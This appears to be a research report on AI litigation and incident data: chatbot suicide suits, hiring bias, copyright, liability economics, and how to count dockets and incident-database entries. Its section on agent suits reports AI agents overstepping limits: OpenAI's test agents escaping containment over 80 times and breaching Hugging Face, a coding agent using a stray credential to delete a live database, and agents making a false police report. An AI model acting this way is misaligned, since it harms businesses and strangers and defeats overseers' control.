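Personalised tools make a class much harder to form, because a chatbot composes each reply for a particular user and can answer the same question differently on another day. No other family can rely on Adam Raine's conversations to prove what ChatGPT told their own child. Customised products cause a similar problem. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. Workday adapts its tools for each employer, so he has to find a fault common to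 many versions. His age discrimination claim has still won preliminary approval to go ahead as a collective action, which is similar to a class action.

Some claimants never get to argue about common questions because a company's terms of service send disputes to private arbitration and forbid group claims. American courts generally enforce such terms.

### Defences that end a good claim

Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. TikTok relied on it when Tawainna Anderson sued over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, who had tried a self-choking "challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended videos of it. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2022. Two years later an appeals court revived it, ruling that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. Cen and colleagues found that the case had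 not reached discovery more than four years after Nylah's death.

Chatbot companies have a weaker argument under Section 230, because their own models generate the replies. But they may argue instead that the replies are the company's own speech, protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's death go ahead, and declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The parties later settled, so the question did not reach an appeals court.

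The main defence in copyright is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on the training claim, partly because the authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their work. He added that authors with better evidence of market harm would likely win. A few months later, a search of Meta's storage found evidence of downloads that the company had denied. A separate claim, that Meta had distributed the books, was still pending in March 2026.

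### Getting the evidence

Cen and colleagues examined how claimants in such cases try to get evidence. They started from disputes they knew, a casebook and news reports, then followed citations and searched legal databases. They found 13 disputes or groups of related cases, about half of them still wholly or partly open in spring 2026. Two had ended in settlements, one in a judgment for the claimants without a trial, and the tenant-screening case in a civil trial. The others were criminal cases and challenges to visa refusals.

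The outcome usually depended on a dispute before trial over access to the system. To get data or code, a claimant has to show why they need it, and the company can insist that they do. But often they can show this only with the data or code they are asking for, which only the company has.

Mobley has met this problem more than once. He got past the motion to dismiss partly because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read the application. When his lawyers asked for the data Workday used to test its tool for bias, Workday answered that the tool was an algorithm rather than a model and that no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that described statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer. The lawyers also asked who had applied, how the software scored each applicant and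 who advanced. Workday said this information belonged to its customers, and the customers sent the lawyers back to Workday.

Disclosure of one program's code can help people in later cases get access to similar programs. The program TrueAllele estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. Defendants asked to inspect its source code in 24 criminal cases, and courts refused in 21. In one of the other three, the defence could point to a flaw in a similar program, which experts had found only because another court had ordered the release of that program's code. The first claimant against a new kind of AI system has no such example to cite.

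Outsiders sometimes collect evidence that no claimant could. Michigan's auditor general reviewed more than 22,000 of the MiDAS fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Each accused person saw only their own case and got no explanation of why the system had flagged them. One group of about 3,000 people later settled for $20 million, but the full list of those affected had about 44,000 names.

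The researchers picked cases in which access to evidence was likely to matter, so their study can't show how often evidence decides AI lawsuits. In one case, people with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a formula that had cut their care budgets, and they succeeded in obtaining its training data, its weights and their own results. The state had no records of accuracy testing because it had never done any. If courts accept that answer too readily, companies have a reason not to test their systems.

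### Whether the defendant can pay

A winning claimant gets nothing from a defendant who has no money or cannot be found. Few victims of synthetic-media scams will identify the scammer, for example, so lawyers have little reason to take their cases.

A defendant's limited assets also weaken deterrence before any harm occurs. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company that could cause more damage than it can pay for will act as if the damage were no larger than its assets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $500 million a year to society (1/2,000 × $1 trillion). If the developer must pay for any harm it causes, up to the value of its assets, the precaution saves it only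 $5 million a year (1/2,000 × $10 billion), so it will not spend $8 million a year on it.

Negligence law does somewhat better. A developer that skips a worthwhile precaution is at fault and risks all its assets, at an expected cost of $10 million a year (1/1,000 × $10 billion). If it takes the precaution, it owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. So it will spend the $8 million if it expects a court to find it at fault for not doing so. But it will not spend $100 million, even though society would gain five times as much. It also has little reason to insure itself for the full $1 trillion, because the extra cover would protect strangers rather than its shareholders.

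### Six harms and where they stop

The table below applies these filters to a typical case of each harm. An unusual case may get further.

| Harm | What helps the claim | Where it is most likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A copied book | A known owner and statutory damages | Defences: fair use, especially without evidence of market harm |
| A chatbot-linked suicide | A known death, a family with standing and often a written log | Causation, if the company does not settle first |
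| A recorded chat | A fixed sum per violation and many similar claimants | Standing in federal court, or the defence that the user consented |
| Biased job screening | Discrimination law and, sometimes, a class action | Access to evidence about other applicants |
| An agent that exceeds its authority without loss | Very little, unless a public official sues | Standing, because nobody has a concrete injury |
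| A catastrophe | Before it happens, almost nothing; afterwards, an obvious injury | Before, the lack of a victim; afterwards, the defendant's ability to pay |

Lawsuits over copied books and recorded chats get further than the injuries alone would suggest, because legislators have set damages for them by statute. Waiting for a victim before allowing a lawsuit is sensible for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because by then the defendant cannot pay for the harm.

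### When an agent harms a business

Harm caused by an AI agent can reach the courts when someone suffers a provable loss, though the table might suggest otherwise. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. A business in that position knows at once that something has gone wrong, probably has logs and can estimate its losses. It is also likely to have a contract with the agent's supplier, which matters because courts routinely compensate purely financial losses in contract claims but often refuse to in negligence claims.

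Contract claims can also avoid some of the argument about how the AI works. Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict, which they say led the insurer to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families can argue that it broke that promise even if the tool's predictions were accurate. UnitedHealth says the tool only guided its doctors. The judge denied the families the source code but ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about the tool's design and use.

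Suppliers' standard terms often exclude lost data and cap liability at the fees paid, so a software customer may recover much less than it lost. A business that pays $200 a month and loses a $500,000 database could recover at most $2,400 if the cap is one year's fees. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but individuals usually can't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent running on Claude that deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. The professor had the legal knowledge to sue, but lecture notes have almost no market value.

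A business with no contract to sue under, such as a company hacked by somebody else's agent, must rely on negligence or computer crime statutes. A defendant is generally not liable in negligence for harm that a reasonable person would not have anticipated, but the position of these businesses may be improving. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see cyber incidents caused by agents as foreseeable, and that companies using such agents will have to take reasonable precautions.

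Even successful business claims may be hard to find. Commercial contracts often require confidential arbitration, and a supplier may quietly refund a customer to keep the account. In either case, an agent has caused a loss and somebody has paid for it, but no court has a record of the dispute.

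## Reading the AI court docket

Analysts usually count AI lawsuits by complaint, by claimant or by coordinated proceeding, in which one judge manages a group of similar suits. These methods can give very different totals for the same docket.

Complaints are the easiest to count because the court numbers each one, but one complaint can cover a huge number of people. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over pirated books, and the settlement covered about 500,000 works. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday is also a single complaint, but Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

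One event can also produce dozens of complaints. On 2 September 2026, lawyers filed thirty complaints against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. NPR had reviewed court filings and found more than 30 earlier suits over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The number of complaints therefore roughly doubled in a day without any new harm occurring.

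Families of seven other Tumbler Ridge victims had already sued in April. If those families filed seven complaints, NPR's earlier total was exactly 30, and the other 23 suits each concern a different event, then the shooting accounts for 37 of 60 complaints (62%) but only one of 24 events (4%).

The best unit to count depends on the question. Events are the closest guide to how often a harm happens, and claimants are the closest guide to how many people it reached. Proceedings show how many judges will get a chance to rule on the common legal questions. An analyst can count any of these units by giving each complaint its own row in a spreadsheet, with columns for the event, the number of claimants and the proceeding.

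### What to record about each suit

The table below lists the main things to record, using the Raine family's suit as an example.

| Field | What to record | Entry for *Raine v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What allegedly happened, to whom and with which product | Suicide of a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT |
| Claimant | Who sued, and their relation to the injured person | His parents, for themselves and on his behalf |
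| Defendant | Who faces the claim, and whether they built or used the AI system | OpenAI, which built it, and its chief executive |
| Cause of action | Every legal claim in the complaint | Product liability, negligence, unfair business practice, wrongful death |
| Court | The court, and whether it is state or federal | San Francisco Superior Court (state) |
| Stage | The last step completed, and any pause | Coordinated with similar suits in February 2026 |
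| Outcome | Dismissal, settlement, judgment or none | None yet |

It is also worth recording the law firm, because a few firms bring many of the suits.

Most of the Raine entries come from a petition that lawyers for seven other claimants filed in November 2025, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The petition summarises eight suits against OpenAI, and its mistakes show why a coder should check such summaries against the complaints. The lawyers gave Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, which moves the median age of the eight users from 31 to 28. They listed a wrongful death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive and suing over her own injuries. They also dated the Raine suit to August 2026, nine months after they filed the petition.

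Case names can also obscure the type of harm. First County Bank is a claimant in another ChatGPT suit, but it sued as executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with the chatbot. A researcher who classified the suit by its name would record it as a business dispute.

Many complaints allege several harms, so it helps to record the main harm and the others in separate columns. For example, the suits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 cover suicide, medical advice, children's data and rogue agents. Recording only the main harm would leave agents out of the data for all eight suits, while giving every harm equal weight would make agents look as important to these suits as child safety.

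### From wrongful arrests to copyright

The first AI lawsuits to attract attention were about decisions rather than chatbots. *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching* (Barcott, 2024) lists several, from 2020 onwards, by people whom police had arrested after a facial recognition error. Borrowers also sued Wells Fargo, alleging that its mortgage software was racially biased. Most claimants relied on established laws, such as civil rights and fair housing laws. Barcott notes that these cases got far less press than the copyright suits that followed.

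Most of the 14 generative AI suits that Solow-Niederman studied in October 2023 were about copyright, and most were in the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies by May 2026.

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks AI copyright suits, listed 85 in the United States and 27 in other countries on 25 February 2026 (*map of ai copyright lawsuits*, 2026). By 31 August it listed 139 in the United States (*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, 2026), an increase of about two a week. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight more in November, so the pace had hardly changed.

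These totals count filings, so they overstate the number of separate disputes. The blog's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) includes every case filed, even if a judge later combines it with others, and judges have combined quite a few. A federal judge in California, for instance, merged three suits by authors against OpenAI into one. The list also includes a suit against OpenAI that a court had split off from one against Anthropic, a suit that the claimant soon dropped, and two suits against Anna's Archive, a pirate library that isn't an AI developer.

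Few of these cases have produced a ruling on whether training on copyrighted work is legal. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the court file had more than 1,300 entries and the case was still open. Wilf-Townsend argues that such delays favour the developers, because judges become reluctant to rule against a practice once a large part of the economy depends on it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest payment so far, but the judge in that case had objected to the pirated copies, not the training.

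Baker Botts counted 58 federal wiretap suits over website chatbots, with the number rising from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. They were among 284 matters it reviewed against deployers, the companies that use an AI system in their business. Because the firm drew on federal dockets, existing trackers and regulators' databases, its set mixes private claims with enforcement actions and probably misses many suits in state courts. It also leaves out claims against developers as such, so dividing the 58 by the blog's 139 would not show how common wiretap suits are compared with copyright suits.

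### The chatbot injury suits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, about eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, which play invented characters. Her lawyers call the case the first wrongful death suit of its kind against an AI company. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* went to a federal court in Florida, with Google and the company's two founders also named as defendants.

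In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's lawsuit go ahead, including the claims of negligence and failure to warn (Chelle and Ahmad 2026, *AI Regulation Report*). She was willing to treat the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its replies. This distinction was important because product liability law generally doesn't cover ideas. She also kept Google in the case but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

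The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. In April the settlement was still not final, and the court had extended the deadline for closing the case.

*Raine v. OpenAI* grew out of Garcia's case. Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped bring that case, used what it had learned about Character.AI to prepare the Raines' complaint, and filed it jointly with the law firm Edelson in August 2025. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family says the product's design kept drawing him back. If the case reaches a jury, jurors will have to use much the same chat logs that both sides rely on to decide what caused his death.

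On 6 November 2025, Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concern suicides, and three concern adults who say ChatGPT caused their delusions. Counting Adam Raine, only two of the eight users were under 18. All eight suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any verdict will be about a product that most users can no longer get.

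That same month Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve suits under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. One likely reason is delay. The Superior Court of California paused all twelve suits until a new judge took over, and the Raines had been waiting longest. Murphy left out a thirteenth suit because he had no sign that its lawyers had given the other parties proper notice. The order names that suit only in a footnote, so an analyst who copied the list of coordinated cases would miss it.

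By late July the group had grown to about two dozen suits. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. Tech Justice Law (2026), as the project now calls itself, expects the three suits it announced in October to join the group. Two of the three are by adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to include no trial date or ruling on the merits for the coordinated cases.

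The Tumbler Ridge suits raise a different legal question, because the claimants were not harmed by their own use of ChatGPT. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for planning gun violence. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another.

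The claimants in the September suits include students, teachers and the principal. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations or politics played any part. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The courts will have to decide whether a chatbot company owes a duty to strangers whom a user might hurt.

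OpenAI is disputing such a duty in another case, brought by a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned.

The range of injuries is also widening. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim by a man who says the chatbot's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

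### Suits over hiring, arrests, crashes and defamation

Most of the other well-known suits concern harm to one person, though Mobley's suit against Workday has grown far beyond that. When he sued in February 2023, it was unclear whether the maker of a hiring tool could be liable for discrimination or only the employer that used it. In July 2024 the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. That ruling could matter to any company that sells screening software.

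Employers have been easier to sue. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal agency's claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants.

Barcott lists six wrongful arrest suits involving facial recognition, three of them against the city of Detroit. One of the Detroit claimants, Robert Williams, settled in 2024 for $300,000, and the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. Detroit may account for half of these suits because its police used the system more often, or because local lawyers were quicker to recognise such cases after the first, so the count doesn't show that its system made more mistakes than others.

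A driver-assistance case has gone much further than any chatbot case. In 2019 a Tesla ran through a junction in Florida with Autopilot on, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the company one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, so an analyst reading the docket in 2026 may learn more about the cars of 2019 than about those now on sale.

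OpenAI has won at least one defamation case without a trial. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. As Chelle and Ahmad explain, the judge gave weight to the product's repeated warnings that it could be wrong. An analyst who records only settlements and verdicts would miss rulings like this, from which companies can learn a good deal about how to avoid liability.

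### Suits over what AI agents did

News searches found four suits in which the main alleged harm is an AI agent's unauthorised action. They also found one claim within a broader suit, Iowa's count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The searches covered recent news, not court dockets, so these figures are minimums.

| Suit | Start | Who sued | Alleged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Dispute began in November 2025 | A retailer | A shopping agent used Amazon's site without Amazon's permission |
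| *LASST v. OpenAI* | 29 September 2026 | A public interest law group | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* | November 2026 | Four advocacy groups | Five developers' agents acted without human control |
| *California v. OpenAI* | 16 November 2026 | The state attorney general | Agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems |

Whether Amazon's suit belongs in the table depends on what "unauthorised" means. Perplexity's agent bought things for customers who had asked it to, so it lacked only Amazon's permission. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court lifted the order in August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove its claim under computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's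 AI shopping agent* that the court took this view because it considered the user, not Perplexity, to be accessing the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

This reasoning may not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and no customer had asked them to break into Hugging Face. If the analyst counts only suits over agents that went beyond what their operator wanted, there are three instead of four.

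The law group in the first of these three, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had to claim an injury of its own, and says it diverted work and resources to respond to the breach. Lotz reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, and that its founder hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the agents acted on their own, because a recent California law rules out that defence.

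The four advocacy groups make a much broader claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint describes an attempted hack of a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes several of the companies' leaders on the danger that AI could destroy humanity.

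Judges have not always welcomed such arguments. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a 200-page complaint about OpenAI's data collection, telling the claimants they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", but let them file a clearer version. The advocacy groups can point to specific incidents and are in a state court, but they will probably still have to show how each company broke the law.

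*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. One incident, in July, involved about 700 agents, according to *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation. California also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

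California's other claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that officials have used against polluters and opioid makers. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". The BBC thought California's suit was the first by a state over the breach. An analyst who coded every claim separately would probably count Iowa's suit, filed a month earlier, as the first.

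Advocacy groups and a state official brought all three suits over agents that went beyond what their operator wanted. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, is not a plaintiff in any of them. The plaintiffs filed the suits within seven weeks of each other and relied on the same California statute, so the suits are evidence of one legal strategy more than of three independent complaints of harm.

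Ordinary business losses are missing from the list. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent used a credential it had found in an unrelated file to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. No lawsuit over the incident seems to have made the news, though the company may have settled privately.

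### Claimants, law firms and places

A few law firms brought many of the chatbot suits. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project brought seven of the eight suits in the November 2025 petition. Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen suits that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed against OpenAI in California before October 2026, and four more that month. Edelson represents both the Raines and the Tumbler Ridge claimants. LASST and another firm, Gerstein Harrow, worked on two of the three rogue agent suits.

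This concentration affects which harms reach court. The Social Media Victims Law Center began in 2021 with claims that social media had damaged young people's mental health, and it now applies the same product liability theory to chatbots. Someone with a similar injury from a chatbot can therefore find lawyers who already have experts and a draft complaint, while someone with an unfamiliar injury may have to persuade a lawyer to start from nothing. The two firms said in their petition that they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants, so the number of suits depends partly on how quickly a few offices can prepare them.

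Copyright claimants, by contrast, include large publishers, record companies and newspapers, which can pay for years of litigation. Publishers are used to protecting their rights in court and don't need to persuade a law firm to take the case for a share of the winnings.

The location of a suit often reflects where the defendant is based more than where the harm happened. Chelle and Ahmad found that California and New York accounted for most of the major AI suits in the set they compiled, and they point to the technology and publishing industries based there. The Tumbler Ridge claimants were hurt in Canada but sued in San Francisco, and the Florida pastor also sued in California. A map of AI harms by courthouse would show a cluster around OpenAI's head office. A separate column for the place of injury would keep it distinct from the place of filing.

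### Why the counts need exposure figures

The docket shows how many suits were filed but not the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened. Without the exposure, an analyst can't tell whether a product drew many suits because it is dangerous or because it is widely used.

Products with similar numbers of lawsuits can have very different rates of lawsuits per user. In November 2025, the two firms behind most of the ChatGPT suits had seven cases pending against OpenAI and six against Character.AI. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users. That is one suit per 3.3 million Character.AI users, about 30 times the rate for ChatGPT, which had one per 100 million. The comparison is rough because the firms had started suing Character.AI a year earlier, and its users may be younger or spend more time on each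 conversation. Hours of use by age group would be a better measure of exposure, but the companies don't routinely publish them.

The same problem arises when one company faces most of the suits. NPR found that most of the chatbot injury cases involved ChatGPT. A March 2025 survey suggested that about 72% of chatbot users had used it, so most suits would involve ChatGPT even if every chatbot were equally safe.

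Exposure alone does not establish causation either. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States, according to the petition. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year if chatbots had no effect. Five of the petition's eight suits concern deaths, which is consistent with a chatbot that causes hundreds of deaths a year and also with one that prevents more deaths than it causes. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the product to determine which is true.

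Other harms need other measures of exposure, such as the number of applications a hiring tool screens, searches a facial recognition system runs, or miles driven with driver assistance. For agents, the obvious measure is the number of runs, weighted by how much access each agent had. Eighty escapes would be alarming in ten thousand test runs but much less so in ten million. California's lawyers may get the number of runs from OpenAI in discovery, though the court could let the company keep it confidential.

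## Reading AI incident databases

Incident databases include many harms that never led to a lawsuit, but they have no exposure figures either, and they depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. An analyst needs to know how news reports become entries before counting them.

### How the two main databases work

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit articles about incidents. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident or one already in the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the database's size at 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, or about 40 each. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some use keyword alerts or search in other languages.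 The reading habits of a fairly small group therefore affect what the database contains.

Editors match articles to incidents by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, point out that this is slow and can be inconsistent, because it depends on an editor's judgement. In one of their examples, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers received treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. An editor had to recognise that both headlines described the same event and decide which figure to use.

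Software compiles most of the OECD monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event into clusters, and a language model sorts the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, so an agent that escapes from a test without hurting anyone is an incident there but a hazard in the OECD monitor.

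The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window. Coverage of a serious incident can go on for months or years, so one death may turn into several entries. The software also picks up articles about general patterns or possible dangers, so some entries don't describe a single event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, and found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing the duplicates and general stories, they had one case left for 2024 and three for 2025.

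The AI Incident Database has fewer of these errors, though its editors sometimes put several related events under one title. Delay is a bigger problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average reporting delay of 170 days for the database's 75 entries on self-driving vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. The most recent months will tend to show fewer incidents than occurred, so Mengesha and colleagues leave out the latest three months when they search the database. That may be too short if other incidents take as long to appear.

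Readers can also overinterpret the entries. Abraham and colleagues describe a 2026 post on the database's blog in which Atherton called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud happening "on an industrial scale". Atherton's post was an informal review of recent entries and could not show how common the fraud was.

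### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database:

- **Detection:** the harm happens in a way that somebody can notice.
- **Attribution:** somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
- **Recording:** somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
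- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Detection and attribution are close to what Felstiner and colleagues called naming and blaming. The later filters differ from those for a lawsuit because nobody has to want a remedy. If an American chatbot produces a shocking reply and a screenshot goes viral, the incident can pass all six filters within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The harm is thinly spread, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes the pattern.

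The losses at each filter multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 harms of each kind occur. The chatbot harms pass each filter with probability 0.9, and the credit-scoring harms with probability 0.5. The share that reaches the database is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53 for the chatbot harms, and

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.016 for the credit-scoring harms.

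The database would contain about 531 chatbot harms and 16 credit-scoring harms, a 34-fold difference, even though the two kinds were equally common and chatbot harms were less than twice as likely to pass any single filter. An analyst who treated the entries as representative would conclude that chatbots caused 97% of these harms.

Multiplying the filters' probabilities gives the exact share of harms that reach the database, as long as each probability refers only to harms that have passed the earlier filters. One very narrow filter can keep out almost all harms. If a harm has a 0.9 chance of passing each of five filters but only a 1 in 100 chance of being disclosed, about 0.6% of such harms reach the database. Incidents inside AI companies may have a similarly low chance of disclosure, since the companies mostly decide which ones to publish.

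Nobody knows the filter probabilities well enough to recover the true number of harms, which would be the number of entries divided by the share of harms that reach the database. If the chatbot harms passed each filter with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, 26% of them would reach the database, and the same number of entries would imply twice as many harms.

### Estimating harmful conversations about self-harm

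Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this problem for one kind of harm. They asked how often chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support, and compared 2024 with 2025.

The analysis began with the AI Incident Database, where a language model found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries described individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies, and three were general accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The model estimated that the entries described 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two of the general accounts.

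Their software is designed to draw no conclusion about a trend when either year has fewer than three matches. By that rule, the two entries for 2024 were too few to use. They therefore made a separate estimate from figures on chatbot use:

1. They combined ChatGPT's published user numbers with its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024, rising to about 243 million in December 2025.
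2. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot and both years gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also published test results for several of its models. From these, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

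| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but people used them so much more that the total harm still rose. Someone who saw only the database entries would think that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

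The estimate's 60% figure for 2024 is an assumption, which the researchers multiplied by 4 million to get 2.4 million. The fall to 33% depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own newer models. Those tests used "challenging" conversations, so 60% may well be too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also had to assume that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. That is doubtful for companion chatbots such as Character.AI's, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users.

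Annual totals also don't show a change within 2025. Under the same assumptions, Americans had roughly 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and about the same number in December 2025, although weekly users increased sevenfold. Most of the 4 million came before August 2025, when newer models lowered the assumed rate.

The researchers classified the harm as "mitigating", which means that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. To test this, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. For example, the true number of harmful conversations in 2024 would probably lie between 1.2 million and 4.8 million. They drew many random combinations from these ranges and found a 58.6% probability that "mitigating" was right and a 9.8% probability that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining 31.6% of draws,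 the trends were too unclear to classify. The error factors were rough judgements, so the 58.6% figure is not accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

The same method produced a more certain result for self-driving cars, whose American operators have to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Because the crash counts were much more reliable, the researchers estimated a 91% probability that "mitigating" was right.

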